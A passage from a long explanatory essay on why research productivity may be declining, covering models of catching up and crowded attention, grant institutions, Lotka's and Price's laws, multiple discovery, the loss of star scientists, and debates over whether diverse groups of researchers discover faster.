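5. The community performs N actions per unit of time, so the average wait is √(πN/2) / N = √(π/(2N)). The speed is one divided by the wait, or √(2N/π).

The same calculation solves the birthday problem. If people enter a room one at a time, it takes about 25 people on average before two share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. In the model, the front moves as soon as someone who has already reached it acts again, and this repeat comes surprisingly early for the same reason.

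A community of 100 climbs about 8 rungs per unit of time, and a community of 10,000 climbs about 80. With a hundred times as many people, the front moves ten times as fast, so output per person falls by nine tenths. Every rung is as easy to climb as the last, but researchers in the larger community spend more of their time catching up. About 8 percent of actions are innovations in the smaller community and 0.8 percent in the larger. (The paper's formula for this share, 2/√(πN), gives figures about 40 percent higher, but they don't match its own result for the speed.)

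In the other version, nobody knows who is ahead. Each researcher innovates with probability q and otherwise picks a colleague at random, copying that person only if they know more. Let u_k be the share of researchers on rung k or higher. In a very large community, it grows at the rate

q(u_(k-1) - u_k) + (1 - q)u_k(1 - u_k)

The first part comes from people who reach rung k by innovating, and the second from people below it who copy someone at or above it. Near the front, u_k is tiny, so 1 - u_k is practically 1. If the front keeps its shape as it moves, u_k there is proportional to e^(-s(k - vt)), where t is time, s says how steeply the numbers thin out and v is the speed. Substituting this into the equation gives

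v = [q(e^s - 1) + 1 - q] / s

The front settles at the smallest v that this formula allows. When s = ln 2, e^s is 2, so the bracketed part equals 1 for any q. The speed therefore can't exceed 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, and it reaches this maximum when researchers innovate about 72 percent of the time. A lone researcher who only innovated would move at a speed of 1, so a community of any size moves at most about 44 percent faster than one person working alone.

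Nunn and colleagues describe these versions as the extremes of a family of models, with real science presumably somewhere between them. In the growth law, full information gives a duplication parameter λ of 0.5, which could explain part of the American record but not all of it. At that value, 23 times as much research effort should have made growth almost five times as fast, but growth fell by nearly half. Catching up would account for roughly a fivefold fall in productivity, leaving more than an eightfold fall to explain.

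The model also assumes that everyone climbs the same ladder, but physicists don't need to keep up with soil science. A hundred separate communities of 100 would climb ten times as many rungs in total as one community of 10,000. If the model is roughly right, adding researchers reduces discoveries per researcher only a little when it creates new fields, and a great deal when it adds people to old ones.

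### When too many papers arrive

Other researchers also have to notice a new idea before they can build on it. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) argue that new ideas become harder to notice as a field grows. Readers with too many papers to read rely on the works everyone knows, so authors present their own work as extending those classics. Meanwhile, attention is split among so many new ideas that none has time to build up a following.

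Chu and Evans tested this on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent received 16.7 percent, and the less-cited half's share had fallen from 43.7 percent to just over 20 percent. The list of most-cited papers also changes less in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's is 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000.

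Citation rankings would become somewhat more stable as a field grows, even if researchers' reading habits stayed the same. In a small field, a paper with 20 citations one year could easily get 15 the next by chance and drop several places. Chance makes hardly any difference for a paper with 2,000 citations.

Fields might also settle on a canon because they get older. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compared the effects of age and size and found that a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation by about 0.09, as much as 15 years of ageing. Size therefore still has an effect, though it is well below the roughly 0.25 per tenfold increase in the raw figures. They also tracked individual authors in electrical engineering and found that the same author's citations were about 2 percentage points more likely to go to the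 top 0.1 percent of papers when the field was ten times larger, so new authors with different habits don't fully explain the shift.

Their most alarming finding is that the share of papers in the top 5 percent by disruption falls from 8.8 percent in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 3.6 percent at 10,000 and 0.6 percent at 100,000. But the number of such papers rises from 88 a year to 360 and then 600. A field with a hundred times as many papers therefore has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, which suggests diminishing returns rather than stagnation. This sevenfold increase is fairly close to the tenfold increase in the model of Nunn and colleagues, though that may be a coincidence, given the known problems with the disruption index.

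Depletion could also produce these citation patterns. If a field's best discoveries came early, later papers would fail to displace them no matter how carefully people read. Clancy treats the patterns mainly as a sign that discoveries are getting smaller, but allows for other interpretations.

### Grants and careers

The institutional explanation is that researchers could discover more if universities and funders let them. Works in Progress points out that industrial laboratories did much of the most important research in the mid-twentieth century and then declined. Universities took over, and their teaching staff in the United States grew from 80,000 in the 1930s to more than 1.5 million. Academics build careers on publications and citations, which reward work that impresses colleagues whether or not it is useful or even true. They must also compete for grants, and some studies suggest that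 applications take up nearly half their time.

Grant committees may also discourage the most original work. Sobkowicz cites a field experiment in which evaluators gave the most novel proposals lower scores, which gives applicants a reason to propose safer work. Consistent with this, Wu, Wang and Evans found that in papers from 2008 to 2012, small teams that acknowledged money from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. The committees may have picked safe projects, or the teams may have felt bound to the plans they had submitted.

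This is decent evidence that institutions waste talent, but they would have to keep getting worse to explain a continuing decline in research productivity. If grant applications went from taking none of a scientist's time to taking half, productivity would halve once, but in the American economy it has kept halving. The complaint also goes back to at least 1948, when, as Sobkowicz recalls, the physicist Leo Szilard wrote a satirical story in which peer review of grants is a way to slow science down. And some of the clearest declines are in research on chips and crops, much of which happens at companies whose staff don't depend on academic grants or citations.

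### What would tell the explanations apart?

A newly opened field offers the most natural test, because its discoveries, textbooks and rivalries all start from almost nothing.

| Explanation | Output per researcher falls with | Prediction for a new field |
|---|---|---|
| Depletion | discoveries already made | High until the easy finds are gone |
| Burden of knowledge | what one must learn first | High, even for people with little training |
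| Keeping up | the number of colleagues in the field | High until the field fills up |
| Crowded attention | the number of papers in the field | High until papers pile up |
| Poor institutions | bad rules for jobs and money | No higher, unless the rules differ |

A burst of discoveries in a small new field would be evidence against the institutional explanation but would fit all the others. Who enters a new field is also evidence. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, which analyzed 1.5 million preprints, found small teams of early-career researchers from varied backgrounds in a field's first stages. This fits the burden of knowledge, which implies that young outsiders can contribute early if there is little to learn. But they may also come because established scientists have more to lose by switching fields.

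New fields that fill up quickly would better separate these explanations. After the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986, physicists rushed into a subject with few results to learn and most of its easy discoveries still to be made. If depletion or the burden of knowledge is the cause, output per person should stay high in such a field until results accumulate. If the cause is crowding or the effort of keeping up with new work, output per person should fall as soon as the newcomers arrive. An old field that suddenly loses people would allow the reverse test. In both cases, the number of researchers would have to change for an outside reason, such as a pandemic or a budget cut, because researchers tend to move to promising subjects and leave exhausted ones.

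AI has begun to increase the number of papers without a matching increase in researchers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites an analysis of 2.1 million preprints that found increases in output per researcher of 24 to 89 percent, depending on the field and the author's background. If the problem is that readers have too many papers to keep up with, citations should concentrate on the classics fastest in the fields where AI has added the most papers, even if the number of researchers there stays the same. But AI may also change what people study. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes research by Evans and colleagues on 41 million papers, which found that AI tools favoured well-established fields over new ideas. That could concentrate citations on the classics even if readers had enough time to keep up.

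## How much depends on a few exceptional scientists?

The growth law treats researchers as interchangeable. But if a handful of people make most of the breakthroughs, a field could grow tenfold and gain very few such people.

*Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) names the two main views after Isaac Newton and the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. Newton said he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and in the Newton view, leading scientists build mainly on the work of other leading scientists. Ortega credited much of experimental science to "fabulously mediocre" men, and in the Ortega view, every breakthrough rests on a mass of ordinary work. People who side with Ortega often add that someone else would soon have made the breakthrough anyway. That is a separate claim, because Einstein could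 have needed almost nothing from ordinary physicists and still have been only a year ahead of a rival.

Nintil's *Newton hypothesis* quotes two estimates of how few scientists matter. Donald Braben assumes that about 300 researchers transformed science in the twentieth century, and Lee Smolin thinks perhaps two dozen theorists are pursuing visionary ideas about quantum gravity and quantum theory. But Braben also believes that almost every serious researcher could make a great discovery at some point, and that few ever try.

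### Who writes the papers?

In 1926 Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician, counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. Under Lotka's law, a field of 10,000 authors with at most 100 papers each would have about 6,100 authors with one paper and 61 with ten.

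Price's law, named after Derek de Solla Price, is more extreme. Under this law, half of all papers come from a group whose size is the square root of the total number of authors. Ten out of 100 authors would write half the papers, but only 100 out of 10,000 would. A field that grows a hundredfold would therefore have only ten times as many highly productive people.

The two laws disagree, though people often cite them together. In the example with 10,000 authors, Lotka's law gives the top 100 about 19 percent of the papers, and it takes the top 750 to reach half. Real figures also count against Price's law. Nintil reports a study by John Ioannidis and colleagues of 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011. By Price's law, about 3,900 of them should have written half the papers. Some 150,000 scientists published every year, and that group must include nearly all the most prolific.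 Even they had a part in only about 40 percent of the papers.

Lotka's law works better as a rough description, although the exponent varies from field to field. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley studied the staff of two American laboratories and found that their output fitted a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the number of papers followed a bell curve. Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, found the same for 26,876 Brazilian researchers with a prestigious fellowship. Everyone in that sample had at least ten papers, so the study can't test Lotka's prediction that most authors write only one or two.

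Shockley also had an explanation for the lognormal shape. To publish, a scientist has to find a good problem, work on it well, notice a result, decide when to stop, write it up and so on, and failing at any step can prevent publication. Because the effects of these abilities multiply, moderate advantages in each can produce a huge difference in output. If there are eight such steps and one person is 50 percent better than another at each, that person will publish about 26 times as much (1.5 to the power of 8).

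Output isn't the same as discovery. The scientists who published every year are named on 87 percent of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. That supports Newton's view less strongly than it seems to, because famous papers often have many authors, and the head of a large laboratory may sign nearly everything it publishes.

### Whose work do the leading papers use?

Citations offer a more direct test, since they show whose work scientists thought worth mentioning in an important paper. Cole and Cole (1972), in *The Ortega Hypothesis*, concluded that a relatively small number of physicists produce the work that later discoveries build on. They examined the references in the most-cited paper of each of 84 physicists. According to Nintil, 60 percent of the references were to researchers at the top nine departments, which employed 21 percent of physicists, and 70 percent were to people with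 at least one award, who made up 26 percent. Cole and Cole suggested that physics might advance just as fast with far fewer physicists.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from these figures. If 40 percent of the references in leading papers were to work by people outside the top departments, some of that work may have been essential. Cole and Cole replied that less distinguished scientists are easier to replace. It would be hard to find another Murray Gell-Mann, who proposed quarks, but much easier to find someone to do the work that he cited once. They may be right, but we can't tell from a list of references.

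Bornmann and colleagues repeated the test on about 868,000 papers from 2003. In all four broad fields, papers in the top 1 percent by citations cited other top papers more often than less successful papers did. The differences were large in the life and health sciences and much smaller in the physical sciences.

Scientists may simply cite what everyone else cites. *Copied citations create renowned papers?* describes a model in which scientists pick a few papers at random and copy some of their references. Papers that already have citations then tend to collect more, and some become famous even though all are equally good. Bornmann and colleagues partly answered this objection by looking only at references to papers from the previous year, whose later fame the citing scientists couldn't have known, and got nearly the same result. Still, papers on a popular subject cite each other and all collect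 many citations, which would produce the same pattern even if none of their authors were exceptional.

American physics departments appointed many more assistant professors in the early 1960s and then cut back sharply, which allowed a different kind of test. If the share of good scientists falls as a field expands, as Price believed, it should have been lower in the large intakes. *Little science, big science revisited* (Cole and Meyer, 1985) found that the share whose work was cited at least once in their first three years stayed about the same. Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of useful contributors grows in proportion to the number of entrants, which contradicts the suggestion Cole had helped to make in 1972.

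One citation is a very low standard, although 45 percent of the physicists hired between 1963 and 1965 had none in eleven years. The result shows that departments weren't running out of competent physicists, but not whether hiring twice as many would have produced twice as many of Murray Gell-Mann's caliber.

### Discoveries made more than once

The best-known evidence that individual scientists are replaceable is multiple discovery, in which two or more people make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz), oxygen (Scheele and Priestley) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the necessary ingredients, a discovery becomes more or less inevitable.

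Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961 and argued that all discoveries are potentially multiple, even those with a single discoverer. Scientists who learn that someone else has solved their problem usually drop it, so many duplicates never reach print. Merton still believed in genius, but he saw a genius as someone who does the work of many people, each of whom could have done part of it. Lord Kelvin, for example, took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, which he shared with about 30 other scientists.

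In the late 1970s the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed that chance could produce the same pattern without making anything inevitable. Suppose that many scientists each have a small chance of making a particular discovery, and that their successes are independent. If m is the average number of successes per possible discovery, the Poisson formula gives the share of discoveries that exactly k people make:

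e^(-m) × m^k / k!

If each possible discovery is made once on average (m = 1), 37 percent are never made, 37 percent are made once and 26 percent are made more than once. Price had already compared these numbers with Merton's collection of 264 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one scientist.

| Independent discoverers | Model, per 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's collection |
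|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.6 | 11 |

The totals agree only because the model starts with 1,000 possible discoveries, but the close match in the numbers of doubles, triples and quadruples is real. The model predicts too few cases with six or more discoverers, probably in part because historians count loosely similar ideas as the same discovery.

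In this model, about 42 percent of the discoveries made are multiples, but more than a third of possible discoveries are never made. So luck could still play a large part in which discoveries are made, even if many of them are multiples. For 95 percent of possible discoveries to be made, m would have to be about 3, and 84 percent of the discoveries made would then be multiples.

Discoveries also differ in how easy they are to make. If the easy half have an m of 1.9 and the hard half an m of 0.1, the average is still 1. The share made more than once rises slightly, to 29 percent, but the share never made rises to 53 percent. Nine in ten of the hard discoveries are never made. Nearly all the multiples come from the easy half, so a list of multiples like Ogburn and Thomas's would show very little about the hard ones.

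Merton's point about abandoned work counts against this, because the record contains fewer multiples than it would if nobody had abandoned their work. The model also covers a fixed period, and a discovery that nobody makes in one decade may be made in the next. Counts of multiples don't measure how long a discovery would have been delayed without its discoverer, which is usually what matters for the pace of science.

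The model provides one reason why more researchers bring diminishing returns, assuming they all choose from the same set of possible discoveries. Doubling their number raises m from 1 to 2, which increases the share of possible discoveries that someone makes from 63 to 86 percent. Twice as many researchers therefore make only 1.37 times as many discoveries, which corresponds to a duplication parameter λ of about 0.45 in the growth law.

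### Relativity without Einstein

Without Einstein, general relativity would probably have been delayed much longer than special relativity. By 1905 several people were close to special relativity. As Simonton (2013) notes in *Scientific genius is extinct*, physics had been at an impasse since 1887, when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the ether, the supposed medium for light. Hendrik Lorentz had published the main equations in 1904. Henri Poincaré had stated the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and worked out much of the mathematics in the same months as Einstein.

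Neither of them gave up the ether, so they might not have taken the last step. But younger physicists were reading their papers, and one of them would probably have taken it after a delay of a few years.

No comparable crisis led to general relativity. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, but few thought this called for a new theory of gravity. Gunnar Nordström proposed a rival theory in 1912 that was consistent with special relativity, but it predicted Mercury's orbit incorrectly and implied that gravity wouldn't bend light. David Hilbert arrived at the final equations at almost the same time as Einstein in November 1915, but the two discoveries weren't independent, because Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory that summer. Without Einstein, Hilbert would probably not have been working on the problem.

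In the 1950s and 1960s, Richard Feynman and others found another route to Einstein's equations, starting from special relativity and quantum theory and asking what kind of particle could carry gravity. So somebody would probably have found general relativity eventually without Einstein, perhaps decades later. Leopold Infeld, who worked with Einstein in the 1930s, recalled that Einstein agreed special relativity would have been found without him after a short delay, but doubted that general relativity would have been known by the time of their conversation.

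These are informed guesses, since nobody can rerun history to test them. They suggest that a discovery depends least on any one scientist when many people already see the problem. Leading physicists were already asking the question that special relativity answered, but Einstein had to persuade them that the question behind general relativity was worth asking.

### When stars die or leave

Sudden deaths come closer to an experiment, because they remove scientists for reasons unrelated to the state of the field. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57. It followed 5,267 of their coauthors and compared them with similar people whose eminent coauthors were still alive.

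After a star scientist died, the coauthors' output, weighted by journal prestige, fell by about 8 percent, or about 5 percent excluding papers written with the star. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and their output never recovered. The average star had 47 coauthors, so their combined loss equaled the entire output of nearly four of them, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

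The losses were largest for coauthors who worked on subjects similar to the star's. The estimates imply a fall of about 17 percent for the quarter whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and about 6 percent for the rest. If the explanation were that stars help their friends get grants, the losses should have been largest when the star sat on committees that award government money or had received a lot of it, but they weren't. Most of the coauthors were no longer working with the star, since on average they had last published together nine years earlier. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas, though they couldn't rule out that stars had also influenced journal editors.

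This is good evidence that some scientists are hard for their collaborators to replace. It is less clear whether they are hard for science as a whole to replace, because the study followed only coauthors, and outsiders may move into the subject after a star's death.

The Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, which began in 1933, was a much larger shock. The economist Fabian Waldinger used it to study physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed at German universities. His *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found that they became less productive after losing a coauthor, but not after losing colleagues in the same department, even outstanding ones. The paper's 2009 version estimated that losing an average coauthor reduced output by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry.

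The dismissals still reduced the output of whole departments. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared their effect with that of the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss lasted. Losing 10 percent of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage than dismissing others. The two findings are consistent if the departments lost the work of those who left and couldn't hire anyone as good, while those who stayed carried on much as before.

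Many of the dismissed scientists continued their research in Britain or the United States, so the department figures overstate what the world lost. They do show how hard it was for a German university to replace its best people under a government that had driven many of them out of the country.

### Talent that never reaches research

A third group consists of people who could have become leading researchers but didn't. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point, out of a possible 42, was associated with about 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations later in life. Gold medallists who earned a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as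 other graduates of the ten best doctoral programmes.

So even among very talented teenagers, those who did best later achieved considerably more, and the difference was greatest for the most exceptional achievements. A medal in the contest may itself have helped their careers. Only about 0.2 percent of the contestants became Fields Medallists, so the factor of fifty is imprecise.

Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34 percent fewer publications and received 56 percent fewer citations than contestants with the same score from rich countries. If those from all poorer countries had matched the rich-country rate, the contestants as a group would have produced about 10 percent more publications and received 17 percent more citations. Agarwal and Gaule can't say how much of the gap is due to a lack of opportunity, because some of these contestants may have trained harder for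 the same score or preferred better-paid work. They also didn't measure whether other mathematicians eventually proved the theorems these contestants might have proved, so the 10 percent isn't an estimate of what mathematics lost. The sample also leaves out everyone whom poverty or discrimination kept from competing.

### What a larger population does to talent

More people should mean more exceptional people, but the best of them needn't be much better than before. Suppose scientific ability follows a normal distribution. The best of one billion people is then about 6.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four billion is about 6.2. But the number of people above any fixed level quadruples. For example, the number more than five standard deviations above the mean rises from about 290 to about 1,150.

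A larger population would therefore barely raise the ability of the greatest scientist of each age, but it should greatly increase the number of scientists of Newton's ability. A bell curve is a crude model of scientific ability, especially this far from the average, and Shockley's argument implies that a small gain in ability can bring a larger gain in output. But the number of people above a fixed level of ability grows in proportion to population under any distribution, as long as the distribution doesn't change.

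Simonton, who had studied scientific genius for more than three decades, suggested in 2013 that it had become extinct. This is puzzling because the world has about five times as many people as in 1900, and a much larger share of them go to university. If one person in 1900 had Einstein's ability, about five should have it today.

Simonton doesn't dispute this. He thinks today's scientists may need more raw intelligence than the geniuses of the scientific revolution did, because they have so much more to learn. By genius he means work so original and surprising that it founds a discipline or overturns one, and he argues that the opportunities for it are gone. Every new natural science in more than a century, such as biochemistry, has been a hybrid of older ones. Large teams do much of the leading research, and most fields have minor unsolved problems instead of the serious anomalies that Kuhn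 thought necessary for a revolution. His argument mostly combines depletion with the burden of knowledge, and it doesn't rely on a shortage of talent.

Under the chance model, geniuses might also seem to disappear because more people can make each discovery. If four times as many people can make a given discovery, m rises from 1 to 4, and the share of completed discoveries with only one discoverer falls from 58 percent to about 7 percent. There would be more brilliant scientists, but each would be easier to replace, and fewer would stand out as the only person who could have made a particular discovery.

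Simonton's weakest argument is that it is "difficult to imagine" that scientists have overlooked a phenomenon worthy of its own discipline. Physicists in 1894 couldn't imagine radioactivity either. He also allows that theoretical physics, Einstein's field, may be an exception. The population figures can't show whether another revolution is possible there, but they make it unlikely that the field lacks anyone talented enough to start one.

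## Does a more diverse set of researchers discover faster?

A field with plenty of talented people can still stall if they all have the same training and try the same things. Many people therefore expect a more diverse group of researchers to discover faster, but they use "diversity" for at least three things. It can refer to who takes part, such as whether women, ethnic minorities, foreigners and people from poor families can become researchers. It can also refer to what researchers know, since a chemist and a statistician bring different facts and methods to the same problem, or to the approaches they try.

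Diversity of backgrounds and diversity of ideas don't always go together. A department may recruit from thirty countries and have everyone work on string theory, and four men from the same school may each try a different idea. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* classifies diversity differently, but warns that confusing diversity concepts can lead to unjustified conclusions.

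### A larger pool of talent

Letting more kinds of people take part can speed up discovery even if the newcomers think like everyone else. Suppose a field admits only the most able 1 percent of men, and ability follows the same bell curve in both sexes. If the field opens the same number of places to women as well as men, it can take the top half percent of the whole population. The average researcher's ability rises from 2.7 to 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, and half the men lose their places to more able women. If the field instead adds places and keeps its old standard, it gets twice as many researchers of the same quality, including twice as many exceptional ones.

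The economists Chang-Tai Hsieh, Erik Hurst, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow estimated in 2019 that lower barriers of this kind, by putting talent to better use across all occupations, accounted for 20 to 40 percent of the growth in US output per person between 1960 and 2010. Over that period, white men's share of the country's doctors and lawyers fell from 94 percent to 62 percent. The estimate depends on a model of how people choose their work, and it covers the whole economy, not just research.

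Much talent still never reaches research. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked patents to tax records for about 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. Early ability explains only part of this. In New York City, where Bell and colleagues also had school records, third-grade math scores (at about age eight) accounted for less than a third of the gap between rich and poor children.

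The people children meet seem to matter a good deal to whether they become inventors. Children who grew up near inventors in a particular technology were more likely to patent in that same technology. For girls, this was true only of women inventors. Families were not randomly assigned to neighbourhoods, but good schools or rich neighbours wouldn't explain such a specific pattern. This pattern is fairly strong evidence that exposure causes some children to become inventors.

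Bell and colleagues calculated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families. The pace of invention might rise by less than that. With a duplication parameter λ of 0.5, it would only double. The new inventors would also have to leave other useful jobs.

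### Getting past each other's dead ends

*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), by Lu Hong and Scott Page, argues that a team chosen at random can beat a team of the best individuals, because the best individuals tend to be alike.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Imagine four designs for an instrument, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Three people each start from one of the designs and improve it as far as they can.

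| Starting design | Solver 1 reaches | Solver 2 reaches | Solver 3 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (25) | B | A | B |
| B (50) | B | C | B |
| C (75) | D | C | C |
| D (100) | D | D | D |
| Average score | 75 | 68.75 | 68.75 |

Solver 1 is the best on average but can't improve B. Solver 2 can't improve A but can improve B to C. If they take turns, solver 1 improves A to B, solver 2 improves B to C, and solver 1 improves C to D. All three solvers together always reach D and score 100, while three copies of solver 1 still score 75 because they all get stuck at B. Even without solver 1, solvers 2 and 3 average 81.25.

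Hong and Page proved a general theorem about such groups. It rests on these assumptions:

- All solvers agree on which solutions are better, and none of them ever makes a solution worse.
- Every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- Wherever the group gets short of the best solution, at least one solver can improve on it.
- A single solver is better on average than all the others.
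- There are unlimited copies of each solver, and several copies together do no better than one.

Under these conditions, a large enough random group will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the best solvers from a much larger pool.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. Suppose there are six kinds of solver, and someone chooses a group of fifty by rolling a die fifty times. The chance that the group lacks at least one kind is only about 1 in 1,500. If someone instead rolls the die 10,000 times and keeps the best fifty solvers, they will almost certainly be fifty copies of the best one, and by assumption fifty copies are no better than one. So the theorem compares one solver with a group that contains that solver and all the others. The assumptions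 guarantee that one solver sometimes fails and that the full group never does.

Thompson also found that the theorem was false as published, because it didn't rule out ties. If B and C are equally good, a solver who can only swap one for the other gets the group no further. Adding the condition that no two solutions have the same value repairs the proof but doesn't make the theorem more informative about hiring. Romaniega points out that, under the theorem's assumptions, a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would solve no more than one copy would. Real people with identical training could divide the work. Copies of an AI model may be closer to what the theorem describes. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) uses a simulation to study how AI could make science more uniform.

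### Variety, randomness or skill?

Hong and Page's simulation is better evidence for their claim than their theorem. It has 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random height that represents the quality of a solution. A solver has three jump lengths, such as 3, 7 and 12, tries them in turn, moves whenever a jump leads to a higher point, and stops when none does. The next member of the group continues from that point.

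*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated this on 1,000 random landscapes with jumps of 1 to 12 and heights up to 100. Nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the nine best, and the random group won 97.6 percent of the time. The best solvers did worse because they had too much in common. On one landscape, all nine could jump 4 and 12 points, so each had only one jump that the others might lack.

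Thompson accepted that random groups win but denied that diversity was the reason. The most diverse groups she could choose did worse than the median random group, but she used Hong and Page's measure of diversity, which compares jumps position by position. By that measure, a solver with jumps 1, 2, 3 is completely different from one with jumps 3, 1, 2, although they have the same three jumps. Grim and colleagues built groups that covered as many different jumps as possible, and these clearly beat the random groups.

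*Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* also defends diversity as the explanation. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects most of Thompson's mathematical criticisms but finds her discussion of randomness valuable. Grim and colleagues' test answers her well on this point, though it also makes the original result less surprising. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that the random group had all twelve possible jumps nearly half the time. Such a group can try every possible jump, but no real field can try every approach.

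The "best" solvers in the simulation also aren't experts in the ordinary sense, because the heights are random and doing well on one landscape gives a solver no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother by choosing heights at random only every few points and drawing straight lines between them. Good solutions then lay near other good ones, and skill carried over from one problem to another. Once the random heights were more than about four points apart on average, groups of the best solvers beat random groups, though only narrowly (0.760 to 0.756 at a spacing of six). But random groups won again when solvers could make longer jumps. At a spacing of eight, this required jumps of up to 24.

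Reijula and Kuorikoski added a staircase of rising values to the landscape, which solvers with the right jumps could climb. Groups chosen for ability usually did better here too, except when the groups were large and the staircase was complicated. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* also links the advantage of random groups to rugged landscapes and a large choice of methods. A variety of approaches therefore seems most useful when a problem has many possible methods and few clues about which will work. These conditions fit a field in crisis better than one in which experts are making regular progress.

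### Dropping a good theory too soon

Researchers can also get stuck because they share their results too quickly. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes four medical researchers who compare a new treatment with an old one they know well. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent respectively, and each works on the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one.

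Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests turn out slightly disappointing. Each disappointing result has a 40 percent chance if the treatment is better and a 60 percent chance if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each one multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

1. The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 66 to 34, or 1.94.
2. After that researcher's own result, the odds are 1.29, a probability of 56 percent. This is still above half, so the tests would continue and could correct the mistake.
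3. After the other researcher's result as well, the odds are 0.86, a probability of 46 percent, and the most optimistic researcher gives up.

The other three now doubt the new treatment even more, so nobody tests it, and no new evidence emerges that could change their minds. The chance of two disappointing results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent.

In Zollman's simulations, groups in which each scientist heard from only two neighbours found the better treatment more often, but more slowly, than groups in which everyone heard from everyone else. Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six scientists and found the same trade-off between reliability and speed.

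Zollman later suggested stomach ulcers as a real case. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than a thousand stomachs, found no bacteria and helped persuade researchers that bacteria couldn't live there. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the early 1980s that bacteria cause most ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. If fewer people had trusted Palmer's result, someone might have found the bacteria sooner.

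Zollman's result holds only under narrow conditions, however. In the original simulations, the old treatment worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied these numbers. With ten scientists who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of sharing less shrank to under 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 percent. The advantage also shrank as groups grew. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, the fully connected group identified the better treatment in 99.12 percent of runs and the sparse group in all of them, but the sparse group took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

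A gain of less than one percentage point in reliability doesn't justify an almost hundredfold delay. In their 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation". Less communication helps the scientists in Zollman's model because some of them keep testing the unpopular theory. A funder could arrange that with less delay by paying a few people to continue while everyone shares their results. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that temporary variety helps in many kinds of model.

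Whether it is better to mix different researchers or group similar ones depends on how they differ. In the simulations in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019), mixing people with different abilities worked best over any period. But grouping people with similar knowledge worked better in the long run, because it preserved the differences between groups. *Challenging the consensus* (2025) also argues that clusters of similar people can help. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* finds that scientists who judge theories by different standards can do better than scientists who share the same standards, but only under certain conditions.

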